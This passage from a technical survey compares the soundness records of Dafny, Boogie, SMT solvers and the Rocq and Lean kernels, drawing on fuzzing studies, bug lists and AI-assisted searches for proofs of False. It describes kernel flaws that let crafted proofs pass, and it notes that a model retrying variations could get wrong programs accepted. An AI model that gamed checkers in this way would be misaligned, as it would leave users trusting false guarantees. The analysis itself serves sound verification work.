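Lean's own automation may make outside solvers less necessary. `grind` alone proved 641 of the 754 conditions. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) warns that searching for proofs inside Lean may take longer than calling an external solver. In tests by He and colleagues, though, `grind` was faster on average in all four groups, among conditions that both tools proved. For Velvet, it took 26 milliseconds, against 461 for the tactic with proof reconstruction. The solver still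 helped with 61 conditions that only that tactic could prove, while 9 others were proved only by `grind`.

### Dafny and Verus today

Neither Dafny nor Verus seems to have a published way to turn its solver queries into kernel-checked theorems. Both normally use Z3, and no checker for Z3's newer proofs has yet been proved correct for arithmetic. The other option is to switch to cvc5, but there seem to be no published measurements of what either tool would lose by switching.

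Switching from Z3 to another solver could take substantial work. Years of use with Z3 have shaped the patterns that verifiers choose for "for all" facts. A different solver may fail on conditions that Z3 proves easily, and programmers would then have to add hints or restructure their proofs. Ordinary changes already broke the AWS authorization team's proofs, and a new solver would probably break far more of them at once. cvc5's Alethe certificates also have gaps that would affect programs that use arrays or machine words.

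A team could keep using Z3 during development and, before a release, run cvc5 with replay on the same conditions. The team would then know which conditions still depended on Z3 because cvc5 or the replay tool could not handle them. Isabelle already has a suitable component, a function by Lachnitt and colleagues called `check_smt`. It reads a problem in the solvers' standard input language together with an Alethe proof, and replays the proof.

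Using `check_smt` this way would require trusting slightly more code than using the `smt` method does. With `smt`, the goal starts as an Isabelle formula, so a mistake in translating it can only make the proof fail. With `check_smt`, the formula arrives as text, and a parser outside the kernel converts it into an Isabelle formula. The parser correctly converts "x xor y" into "y is not equal to x", for instance, but an incorrect conversion could lead Isabelle to prove a different formula from the one the verifier wrote.

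### A valid formula for the wrong program

Replay proves that a formula is valid, but it can't show that the formula correctly represents the program. If a front end for Rust treated machine integers as unbounded, the kernel would correctly accept the coefficients 1 and 1 for an absolute-value function, even though the function can overflow.

Contradictory axioms get through replay in the same way, because the solver can give a valid proof that the query is unsatisfiable. That proof may reach the contradiction without using the negated claim, which is a clue that the axioms are inconsistent. Unreachable code produces the same pattern for legitimate reasons, so the pattern can only serve as a warning.

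A theorem about the program also needs a certified translation, and the solver's proof and the translation's proof must concern the same formula. In Velvet, Lean's kernel can check that they match, because the condition, its proof and the theorem linking it to the program are all in Lean. Nezamabadi and colleagues' verified Dafny generator could allow the same check in HOL4, once somebody connects it to a solver whose proofs HOL4 can replay.

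## How often verifiers and solvers accept false claims

Certifying a verifier's translation and replaying its solver's proofs take a lot of work, and whether that work is worthwhile depends partly on how often verifiers and solvers accept false claims. Most of the evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many random inputs and looks for wrong results. Release notes and issue trackers also list bugs that developers and users came across.

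Fuzzing studies use the word "soundness" for faults with different consequences. A verifier fault, such as a missing check in the front end, can make Dafny accept a program that violates its specification. A solver fault can do the same if the solver returns "unsat" for a formula that has a solution. A compiler fault makes the compiled program behave differently from the source program, but it doesn't cause a false acceptance, because the verifier's result for the source program is still correct.

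### Amazon's search for bugs in Dafny

Fuzzing a verifier requires knowing the right verdict for every random program. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) describes XDsmith, a tool that meets this requirement by generating programs with only one possible execution. The programs take no input and have no loops or recursion. XDsmith gives each method call its own copy of the method, compiles and runs the program, and records the values that go into and come out of each method. Those values become the specification. For example, an absolute-value method in the paper has the precondition that the input is −42 and the postcondition that the output is 42.

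XDsmith then adds random assertions. If all of them were true when the program ran, Dafny should accept the program, so a rejection may point to a completeness bug. If any was false, Dafny should reject the program, so accepting it would be a soundness bug.

Amazon ran XDsmith for three months on 100 parallel threads, half for the verifier and half for the compilers, at about 100,000 programs a day. Dafny's developers confirmed 31 bugs:

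| How the team found the bug | Verifier, soundness | Verifier, completeness | Compilers | Pretty printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the verifier | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests of the compilers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| By hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 19 | 1 |

The tests designed to expose soundness bugs found none. The team came across two of the three soundness bugs while testing compilers, and the third turned up while somebody was writing down Dafny's rules for XDsmith.

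In one of the three, Dafny let a program create an array without giving its length, which the language forbids. The C# compiler then rejected the generated code, so this bug would have been hard to miss. The bug that the team found by hand involved maps. Dafny can collect a map's values into a set, whose elements must support an equality test. Functions don't support one, but Dafny didn't check whether the map's values were functions. Dafny should have rejected both programs before any proving started, so a better solver would have made no difference.

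The verifier helped expose one of the compiler bugs. Every Dafny compiler translated the superset operator as the subset operator, so they all gave the same wrong answer and comparing them could not reveal the bug. XDsmith detected it because the running program printed "true" for a false comparison, while the verifier rejected the assertion that the comparison was true.

The dedicated tests found no soundness bugs, but this is weak evidence that the verifier is sound, because XDsmith covers only part of the language. It leaves out operations that change objects in memory, and its annotations contain no quantifiers. In a separate experiment, 100 generated programs exercised roughly 30 percent of the verifier's code, while a single solution to a verification competition problem exercised 27 percent of the lines.

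### Soundness bugs in Dafny's release notes

Dafny's own records give a better idea of which faults occur in the parts that XDsmith skipped. Between versions 4.6 and 4.11, the developers fixed at least ten bugs that either the release notes or the issue tracker identify as soundness problems:

| Version | Fixes | What the bugs concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 1 | Predicates that compare memory at two moments |
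| 4.7 | 1 | Constructors that promise newly allocated objects |
| 4.8.1 | 2 | Whether a user-declared type has any values |
| 4.9.1 | 4 | Constructors, equality tests (two bugs), and an option to verify only part of a program |
| 4.11 | 2 | Opaque blocks, and an axiom about memory |

The bug that Dafny's *Releases* (2024) lists for version 4.6 is typical. A two-state predicate relates an earlier state of memory to the current one. Dafny did not check that the objects passed to such a predicate existed in the earlier state, and an object created since then has no earlier state. The bug that Dafny fixed in version 4.7 also involved claims about which objects are new.

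One of the two bugs in 4.8.1 concerned types that programmers declare by copying an existing type. According to Dafny's *Issues* (2024), the verifier assumed that such a type had at least one value if the declaration added no constraint. It did not check whether the original type had any values. If the original type has none, the assumption is false and anything follows from it. Lean-SMT also has to guard against this.

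The memory axiom in Dafny 4.11 is a more serious kind of mistake for anyone who hopes to certify translations. According to Dafny's developers, the front end generated an axiom about allocated objects for functions in general, when it should have done so only for functions that read the heap, the memory where objects are stored. The Boogie certificates that Parthasarathy and colleagues built assume such axioms, so they would not detect a false one. Certificates like the ones they built for Viper, which justify the front end's axioms, could detect a Dafny axiom that contradicts the others.

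Two of the fixes in Dafny 4.9.1 show how varied these bugs are. In one case, the verifier assumed some facts about an object that may not hold until its constructor has finished setting it up. The other bug was outside the logic, in a feature that saves time during development by letting programmers mark a declaration so that Dafny verifies only that one. Dafny did not confine the mark's effect to the current file, so code in other files could apparently go unverified.

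Most of these bugs involve objects, constructors or user-declared types, which XDsmith never generated. They also look like plausible mistakes in such a large front end. In most cases the developers knew the right condition but forgot to check it somewhere.

Dafny has some checks for inconsistent axioms and assumptions. Version 4.4 introduced an option that warns about contradictory assumptions, though the developers left it hidden because it sometimes gives false alarms. Version 4.8.1 added a way to prove a fact in Dafny and export it as a Boogie axiom, to show that parts of Dafny's built-in axioms are consistent. The developers warn in the release notes that this can become circular. If someone defines sequences using maps and maps using sequences, the proofs probably guarantee nothing.

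Soundness bugs make up a small share of all reported problems. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, lists 29 Dafny issues labeled as verifier bugs that let an incorrect program run, compared with 653 labeled as bugs in general. The site doesn't give the period these counts cover, and developers don't label every issue consistently, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

Verus seems to have no comparable study, either by fuzzing or by a systematic review of its bug reports. Rust's ownership rules may spare Verus some of Dafny's bugs, since several of the ten fixes concern reasoning about memory. But Verus adds its own special types and proof features to Rust, and its translator has to handle Rust's traits, generics and fixed-size integers. The published evidence doesn't show whether Verus has more or fewer soundness bugs than Dafny.

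### Three million programs for Boogie

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (Losavio, Paganoni and Furia, 2025) describes a larger test, of Boogie, although it covers a much smaller language. The researchers wrote a simple interpreter for a subset of Boogie and generated three million random programs. They ran each program step by step in the interpreter and compared the result with Boogie's attempt to verify it. If Boogie accepted a program in which the interpreter reached a false assertion, that would be a soundness bug.

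About two million of the programs had errors in their names or types, and Boogie caught all of them. The interesting results come from the remaining million or so:

| Result of running the program | Boogie accepted | Boogie rejected | Boogie timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion failed | 0 | 667,397 | 11 |
| The program finished without a failure | 6,981 | 349 | 0 |
| The program entered an infinite loop without a failure | 258,808 | 64,998 | 15 |
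| The interpreter gave up | 1,223 | 480 | 0 |

Boogie rejected 65,347 correct programs, about a fifth of the total, largely because the generated programs had no loop invariants. When Losavio and colleagues had Boogie look for invariants itself, rejections fell by 77 percent. Still, some of the rejected programs needed no invariant. In one, the loop's condition was false from the start, so the assertion Boogie flagged could never run.

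Boogie accepted none of the 667,397 failing programs, which is the important result for soundness. If each failing program had the same fixed chance of being accepted, that chance would be below about 4.5 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. A verifier that rejected everything would also have no false acceptances, so it matters that Boogie accepted 265,789 programs that the interpreter confirmed as correct. Boogie also accepted 1,223 programs on which the interpreter gave up, and whether those are correct is unresolved.

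The bound applies only to programs like those tested. The subset has integers, booleans, assignments, `if`, `while` and `assert`. It leaves out `assume`, procedure calls, quantifiers, maps and axioms, which front ends such as Dafny's use heavily. Every variable also starts with a known value, whereas a real verification condition has to cover all values at once. The test could not have revealed any of the ten Dafny bugs, because they occur in Dafny's front end, before Boogie receives the program.

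Losavio and colleagues make a similar point about the solver, Z3. It has had soundness bugs, but triggering one takes unusual formulas that a random program is unlikely to produce. Boogie also rewrites the program before Z3 sees it, which makes it harder to write a program that triggers a particular bug.

### Wrong "unsat" answers

Researchers who fuzz solvers directly don't face that obstacle, and they have found many more bugs. The number that matters for verification is the number of wrong "unsat" answers. If a solver wrongly answers "sat", the verifier rejects a correct program, and if the solver crashes, a well-built verifier reports a failure. (IronFleet's build tool, which ignored crashes, shows that not every tool is well built.)

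Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, describe a year of testing Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Their tool replaces some of the operators in an existing formula with others of the same type, such as < with ≥. It then gives the new formula to both solvers and looks for disagreements and crashes. The developers confirmed 819 distinct bugs, of which 184 were soundness bugs, 27 of them in CVC4 and the rest in Z3. The remaining 635 were crashes, invalid solutions to satisfiable formulas, and other faults.

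The figure of 184 includes both wrong "sat" and wrong "unsat" answers, so it is an upper limit on the wrong "unsat" answers in that campaign. Mansur, Christakis and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, looked only for wrong "unsat" answers. Their tool starts with a formula and one of its solutions, and builds new formulas that the same solution satisfies. With the solution x = −1, for example, it could combine x < 0 and x + 3 > 0, which are both true. Any "unsat" answer for the new formula must therefore be wrong. They found 29 such bugs across seven solvers.

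The two campaigns are several years old, and developers fixed most of the bugs, so the totals aren't estimates of how many remain in current versions. They do show that a mature, widely used solver can contain dozens of soundness bugs at once. Losavio and colleagues ran Boogie with Z3 4.8.8, released in 2020, so it probably contained some of the bugs the fuzzers found that year. Yet none of their million well-typed programs produced a known false acceptance.

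Many solver bugs could never affect a particular verifier. Dafny treats a string as a sequence of characters and describes sequences with its own axioms, so a bug in Z3's built-in theory of strings shouldn't matter to Dafny users. A bug in linear arithmetic or in the handling of quantifiers would matter much more. To find out how many bugs are relevant, someone would have to rerun the fuzzers on the kinds of formulas that Dafny and Verus produce, with the solver options those tools use.

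### Wrong code from a correct proof

*Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*, a 2024 study from Imperial College London by Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, describes two fuzzers for Dafny's compilers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz. Both cover features that XDsmith lacks, such as loops. They compile each random program to several languages and compare the outputs. They also work out the expected output independently, so they can catch a mistake that all the compilers share.

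The researchers found 24 new bugs and classed nine as soundness issues, meaning that the compiled program runs but misbehaves. Dafny's developers had given five of the nine that label, and the researchers classified the other four themselves. They switched the verifier off to save time, so their study provides no evidence about false acceptances.

One of the nine bugs affected Dafny's Java compiler. A test program put a single array into a set and asserted that the set had one element, which is true by Dafny's rules, but the Java version counted two elements. In another case, the Python and C# versions crashed when a collection had more elements than a machine integer can represent, although Dafny's integers have no upper limit. A proof about the source program does not rule out either fault.

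The other 15 bugs made the compiler crash or produce code that the target language's own compiler rejected, so a team will notice them before it deploys anything. Donaldson and colleagues consider silent miscompilation "arguably worse still" than a bug in the verifier, because neither code review nor verification will catch it.

Fuzzing has since become part of Dafny's development process, at least experimentally. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson) describes a system that runs a short fuzzing campaign whenever somebody proposes a change to Dafny. The researchers found three more compiler bugs while building and deploying it. The system worked less well on a compiler still under development, where it mostly reported problems the developers didn't find useful.

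Compiler bugs matter to anyone who runs verified software, but they are a poor argument for choosing a kernel over an SMT-based verifier, because a program proved correct in Lean also has to go through a compiler before it runs. The remedy is a verified compiler, such as the one Nezamabadi and colleagues built for a subset of Dafny, or testing like that which the AWS authorization team did on its own compiler.

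### What the counts measure

The totals from these studies look comparable, but they count different things:

| Study | Target | Total | "Soundness" faults | Meaning of "soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irfan and colleagues | Dafny's verifier and compilers | 31 bugs | 3 | The verifier accepts a program that it should reject |
| Losavio and colleagues | Boogie | 65,347 rejected programs | 0 | Boogie accepts a program that fails when run |
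| Winterer and colleagues | Z3 and CVC4 | 819 bugs | 184 | The solver gives a wrong answer in either direction |
| Mansur and colleagues | Seven solvers | 29 bugs | 29 | The solver wrongly answers "unsat" |
| Donaldson and colleagues | Dafny's compilers | 24 bugs | 9 | The compiled program misbehaves |

The studies in the table don't all mean the same thing by "bug". Losavio and colleagues count programs, and thousands of rejected programs may have the same cause. Boonriong and colleagues' total depends on their rule for deciding when two miscompilations are the same bug. They assume that a single change to the code introduces at most one bug.

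The totals also depend on how long people search and what obstacles they meet. When XDsmith found a bug, the team stopped it from generating the feature responsible to avoid repeat reports, which also hid any other bugs in that feature. Donaldson and colleagues had similar trouble with what they call fuzz blockers, bugs so common that hardly any test gets past them. One crash cut the rate at which DafnyFuzz could compile programs to 3 percent of its earlier level.

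The number of reported bugs also depends on how much attention experts give a tool. Rustan Leino, who designed Dafny, reported both of the bugs about empty types on the same day in June 2024. A verifier whose designers rarely review its rules would have fewer reports of this kind and could easily have more bugs. Dafny's developers also label soundness problems in public, which makes their tool look worse than one whose release notes mention only "various fixes". For the same reasons, comparing ten soundness fixes in Dafny with the number of known bugs in a proof assistant's kernel doesn't show which is safer.

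Old bug counts go out of date because new features bring new bugs. Dafny 4.9 introduced opaque blocks, which hide parts of a proof to speed up verification, and Dafny 4.11 fixed a soundness bug in them. Fixes can also introduce bugs. The crash that held up DafnyFuzz came from a fix for a different bug.

None of the counts gives the probability that a wrong program will pass. A soundness bug harms an honest programmer only if it hides a mistake. The known Dafny bugs tend to need something odd, such as a set of functions or a copy of a type that has no values. People seldom write such things by accident, which helps explain why large verified systems show so few failures traced to the verifier, even though Dafny has had ten soundness bugs. A model that tries thousands of variations until one passes may well write them, so the low rate of accidental failures is a poor guide to how often it would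 get a wrong program accepted.

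## How often kernels accept false claims

The bugs in Dafny and Z3 are an argument for kernels only if kernels have a better record. Rocq's record is the easiest to examine. The file *critical-bugs.md*, in the prover's source code from when it was still called Coq, lists the known critical bugs since version 8.0. Each entry gives the affected versions and the person who found the bug, and often includes an estimate of how likely a user is to trigger it by accident.

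Most of these bugs let someone prove False, a proposition that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a proof of False is the standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug in a kernel.

### Twenty years of critical bugs in Rocq

The copy of the list that came with version 8.20 in 2024 has 55 entries:

| Part of Coq | Entries |
|---|---|
| Typing rules, including the guard checker | 6 |
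| Module system | 5 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Primitive projections (built-in access to the fields of a record) | 3 |
| Evaluation of programs inside proofs | 19 |
| Conflicts with axioms in the libraries | 6 |
| Other fixed bugs | 3 |
| Bugs not yet fixed | 6 |

People often put Rocq's rate at about one soundness bug a year. That fits the first four rows, which contain 21 fixed bugs from roughly twenty years. Most of the 19 evaluation bugs come from optional fast evaluators.

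The guard checker, one of two parts of Rocq's kernel where these errors recur, makes sure that recursive functions terminate. In Rocq a function can be part of a proof, so a function that never returns can lead to a proof of False. Suppose the kernel accepted a definition under which f(n) = f(n) + 1 for every n. Then f(0) would be a number equal to its own successor. Arithmetic proves that no such number exists, and the two facts together prove False. The guard checker prevents this by requiring each recursive call to receive a piece of the original argument, such as the tail of a list. The rule gets complicated when functions call one another, or when one recursive function contains another.

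Universes prevent a different contradiction, something like Russell's paradox, which would arise if a type of all types contained itself. Rocq and Lean avoid this by sorting types into levels, where each level belongs to the next one up. Rocq's users rarely write the levels themselves. The kernel collects constraints such as "level i is below level j" and checks that some choice of numbers satisfies all of them. If it loses a single constraint, it may accept a proof that derives the paradox.

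Some of these bugs lasted for years. In May 2006, a developer added template polymorphism, which lets one type definition work at several universe levels. The kernel failed to collect some of the constraints this feature needs, and nobody fixed this until August 2019. Three months later, the developers fixed a second set of missing constraints in the same feature. In the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a developer explained that a serious change to the kernel's theory traditionally needs a peer-reviewed paper, and that a few people then go over the code. But he called template polymorphism "outright broken" and the module system "fuzzy".

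The developers thought eight of the 21 bugs were unlikely to affect anyone by chance. They described six as a real risk in at least some projects and gave no clear rating for the other seven. As in Dafny, such a bug harms honest users only if it also hides a mistake of theirs, so the record is fairly reassuring for them.

The list also reflects who was looking for bugs. It credits one developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, with 13 of the 55 entries, alone or with others. The list kept growing after 2024. The announcement of version 9.1 (Rocq, 2025) puts a fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies" first among the main changes.

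### Lean 3 and the HOL provers

Lean 3 has no known soundness bug in its kernel. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lean 3 had a much shorter life than Rocq, and most of its users had moved to Lean 4 by the end of 2023, before language models were good at finding such bugs. But Lean 3 was a working prover with a large mathematical library and a much richer logic than HOL Light's.

The HOL provers have had faults too. Adams described a way around HOL Light's kernel that used OCaml and didn't involve the rules of inference. Isabelle had a fault closer to the logic. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle checked the definitions of constants for circularity but missed cycles that included a type definition. The developers then strengthened the check. These provers don't seem to have a public list of faults as thorough as Rocq's, so it is hard to estimate their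 rate of faults.

### Stérin's search with Claude Opus 4.6

All of this evidence comes from bugs that people found by reading code or by chance. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6 hints from experts and asked it to search for proofs of False in Rocq, in Lean's official kernel and in two independent Lean checkers: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean.

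The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the hints for Rocq were better. A good hint can matter a lot because it tells the model which few hundred lines to study. The result shows that a model could find faults that Rocq's developers had missed, but it is much weaker evidence about which kernel has more faults.

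At least two of the faults credited to Stérin were in the guard checker. Red Hat's *Bug 2523103 (CVE-2026-72703)* (2026) describes one that entered the code in Coq 8.20. When the checker decided which parameters of a group of functions stay the same throughout the recursion, it ignored calls from one function in the group to another, so it could accept a recursion that never ends. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with this bug.

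VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes the other bug. The guard checker failed to follow a recursive function passed as an argument to another recursive function. VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2 as affected. If that range is right, the bug is older than the whole public list, and experts missed it for two decades.

Rocq (2026) lists a kernel fix in version 9.2, whose release notes date from March, for the treatment of unchanging arguments in nested recursive functions. More reports followed. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* credits Yann Leray and Brossard with a case in which the kernel rewrites a type but doesn't recheck its record of which values count as smaller. When VulnCheck described the bug, the developers had not yet merged an existing fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*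 describes a constraint between universes that the kernel stops enforcing once a module closes, and gives no fix.

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the axioms behind a theorem. Careful users run it to check for escape constructs. For the bug that Red Hat describes and the one with the lost constraint, the command reports that the proof of False depends on no axioms, so this check does not detect either one.

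### Lean's July

Soon after the clean result for Lean's official kernel, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026 to fix a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel rejects definitions and theorems that contain free variables, which are placeholders with no meaning outside the expressions that introduced them. However, it did not check for free variables in opaque declarations, whose values other proofs cannot unfold.

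Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. A metaprogram is code that builds Lean declarations and proofs, as tactics do. According to the release note, such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs that may be intended to deceive.

The next case was harder to dismiss. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

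The refutation was false. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by skybrian, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

### The check that was missing

The bug was in the handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. This one describes trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees:

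```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The type is nested because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. To check it, Lean's kernel creates an auxiliary type that stands for "list of trees", replaces `List Tree` with that type, and checks the two definitions together, as if the user had written both.

Some container types take an extra parameter that none of their fields use, which Lean's developers call a phantom parameter. The auxiliary type describes only the fields, so it omits this parameter. According to Lean's test *nested-unused-param*, a checker that examines only the auxiliary type misses the argument given for the parameter. Lean's kernel had this flaw, so it could accept an argument that was not a valid Lean expression, which someone could then use to derive False. The fix makes the kernel check those arguments as well.

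Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this bug, because the front end checks the argument before it reaches the kernel. An attacker would have needed a metaprogram that sends the declaration straight to the kernel. The front end's check therefore protects honest users, but not anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source. According to Lean's release note for 4.32.2, the bug could be exploited even with comparator.

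nanoda did check the phantom argument. Its own bug was that it failed to verify the type name in a projection, an expression that takes one field out of a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this separately, and a fix had come out a week before the report of the Lean bug. The false refutation combined the two faults, by placing an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one spot where Lean's kernel didn't look.

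The two bugs came to light in the same month. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was coincidental but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both surfaced then because models strong enough to find them had become available.

De Moura classified the fault as an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The distinction matters to logicians because the rules on paper remain consistent, but it makes no practical difference to a user who has accepted a false theorem.

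### The faults that turned up afterwards

Once people were looking closely at this part of the kernel, they found more. Version 4.33, from 10 August, has a section on kernel soundness with 12 changes. Lean's release notes sort them by whether they fix a soundness bug and whether it affects comparator. Half concern known or possible soundness problems:

| What the kernel now checks or handles correctly | Lean's classification | Affects comparator |
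|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | Soundness bug | No |
| Arguments for phantom parameters (the Collatz case) | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Universe levels that may turn out to mean Prop, the universe of propositions | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own names for auxiliary types | Soundness bug | No |
| A fault in the module system | Soundness issue | No |
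| Free variables in other places | Possible soundness issue | No |

The other six changes tighten the kernel without fixing a known soundness bug. One makes the kernel check the names in two projections when it compares them, a check similar to the one nanoda had lacked.

The next release, 4.34, closed three more routes to False. Two were in the kernel and one was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. According to Lean, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models, and each needs an input that somebody has constructed deliberately. (The false proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) came from a string function and was not a kernel bug.)

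One of Selsam's examples involves a gap in how Lean's kernel compares expressions, rather than just a forgotten check on an argument. The kernel sometimes finds that A equals B and B equals C, but fails to find that A equals C. Lean's test *rec-of-subst-prop* shows how this gap could lead the kernel to treat a type as a proposition in one form and as ordinary data in an equal form. In Lean, any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal, so if data can pass for a proof, the kernel may treat different values as equal. The repaired kernel must work out a definite universe for a type before treating it as a proposition.

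The site that hosts this test also runs the kernel from Lean 4.28, five versions before 4.33, and that kernel accepts the false proof. The fault was therefore probably already present in March, when Stérin's search of Lean's kernel found nothing. Whether a search finds a fault depends on the model and the hints as much as on the kernel.

From 4.32.1 to 4.34, Lean's developers fixed at least seven definite soundness problems in or closely connected to the kernel. That is close to the ten fixes in Dafny, but the counts don't show which tool is sounder, because several people were attacking Lean's kernel with strong models that summer and nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on Dafny. Lean's count does refute the stronger claim, sometimes made by advocates of kernels, that a kernel reduces soundness bugs to rare oddities.

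### Paulson's diagnosis

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He argued that Lean and Rocq put too much of their logic in the kernel, including things that other provers derive from simpler principles. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and wrote that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

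Recursive functions show what he has in mind. HOL Light's kernel has ten rules of inference and knows nothing about recursion. To define a function on the natural numbers, code outside the kernel relies on a theorem that it has already proved:

```
for every value a and function g, there is exactly one f such that
    f(0)     = a
    f(n + 1) = g(n, f(n))    for every n
```

A user who wants the factorial function supplies a = 1 and g(n, m) = (n + 1) · m, and the theorem guarantees that the function exists. For f(n) = f(n) + 1, the code has to prove that such a function exists before defining it, and the proof fails because there isn't one. A bug in this code could make it reject good definitions, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a bad one. Rocq's kernel relies on its guard checker to determine which definitions are safe, so a bug in the checker can make the kernel accept a bad definition.

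The HOL provers treat inductive types the same way. To introduce lists, code outside the kernel finds a set of existing objects that can represent them, proves that the set isn't empty, and has the kernel create a new type that corresponds to it. The kernel needs one general rule for new types and doesn't have to handle nesting, so the Collatz bug has no counterpart there.

People who prefer Lean or Rocq have good reasons for wanting the kernel to do more. These provers store their proofs, and a proof that recorded every step of a calculation could become enormous. The kernel therefore does the calculation itself, as it did when it unfolded `myAbs`, and the stored proof doesn't include the steps. HOL Light doesn't have this problem because it discards the steps.

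Users of dependently typed proof assistants also want to run their definitions as programs. Dependent types let a type mention a value, as in "matrix with m rows and n columns", so the type checker rejects a product of matrices whose sizes don't fit. HOL's simpler types need workarounds to do this. Many users treat the choice between this convenience and a system with fewer rules as a matter of taste, but it has practical consequences for someone who has to accept proofs from strangers.

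Dependent types don't require everything in Rocq's kernel, though. Lean's kernel has no guard checker, so it can't have the guard-checking bugs found in Rocq, including both that VulnCheck credits to Stérin. Instead, Lean's kernel gives each inductive type a basic recursion principle. Code outside the kernel has to express every recursive function in terms of that principle, or justify it by a separate proof that the function terminates. If that code makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the definition, much as in HOL Light.

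Lean 3 kept nested inductive types out of the kernel. Lean 4 moved them in, and the Collatz bug was in the kernel's handling of them. Lean's contributors have since discussed moving the construction out again, so that the kernel would only have to check the result.

### Lines of code or complicated rules

Here are the sizes from Adams, with van Doorn's rough guess for Lean, next to what each kernel does and what people have found in it:

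| System | Lines counted | Main work of the kernel | Known soundness problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 900, logical core | Ten inference rules and simple definitions | Scripts could bypass the kernel through OCaml |
| Isabelle | About 18,000, core system | Simple inference rules, and definitions that may share a name | Several, including missed circular definitions |
| Rocq (Coq 8.4) | 13,100, logical core | Inductive types, guard checking, universes, modules, evaluation | 55 listed critical bugs up to version 8.20, and more since |
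| Lean 4 | Perhaps 20,000 | Inductive types, nesting, universes, evaluation | At least seven fixed from 4.32.1 to 4.34 |

As far as anyone knows, Isabelle has a much better record than Rocq, even though Adams counts more lines of code for it. The comparison is loose because that count covers more than the rules of inference. Still, what the code does seems to matter more than how long it is. The guard checker is a modest part of Rocq's kernel, but it has produced bugs from 2008 to 2026. Isabelle's failures to detect circular definitions also came from an addition to the basic logic, the ability to define one constant differently at different types.

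Complicated features also interact. Five of the entries on Rocq's list are in the module system, and most of those come from how modules handle universes. Each feature may be sound by itself, but the code that joins them may drop a constraint. Ten features form 45 pairs that could interact, and a reviewer who reads the kernel one file at a time will easily overlook some of them.

Sometimes nobody is sure what the correct rule is. After the Collatz fix, a contributor pointed out a related declaration that the fix didn't cover. Lean's test *nested-nonuniform-param* lets a checker either accept or reject it, because no one has derived False from it or settled which answer is right. Such a dispute is hard to imagine in HOL Light, because its rules fit on a page.

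Choosing the smaller of two kernels can mean choosing the less safe one. Most of the bugs described here are missing checks, and adding a check makes a kernel longer. Before the July fixes, Lean's kernel accepted a refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The fixes made it safer and probably a little longer.

Simple rules don't guarantee a sound verifier either. In a Hacker News discussion that RebelPotato started, a programmer described finding soundness bugs in a couple of major verifiers for Metamath, a system so simple that a verifier does little more than substitute strings of symbols. He blamed the small number of people who use Metamath and the even smaller number who study its verifiers, and was reluctant to call any approach inherently less prone to bugs. His point also applies to HOL Light, which has a good record, but no one has published a model-driven search of its kernel like the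 2026 searches of Rocq and Lean. The kernel has only a few hundred lines and ten rules, so such a search would take little effort, and it would test Paulson's argument far better than the existing bug counts can.

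## Whether several checkers, or checkers proved sound, make up for kernel bugs

Users who worry about kernel bugs have two remedies that don't depend on the kernel's size. They can run a proof through several checkers, so that a false proof has to get past all of them, or they can use a checker that somebody has proved sound. In a forum discussion that covered AI-generated proofs, Rute (2025) suggested that users who wanted more assurance could run several external checkers, help finish verifying lean4lean, or do both.

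### Rechecking a proof as data

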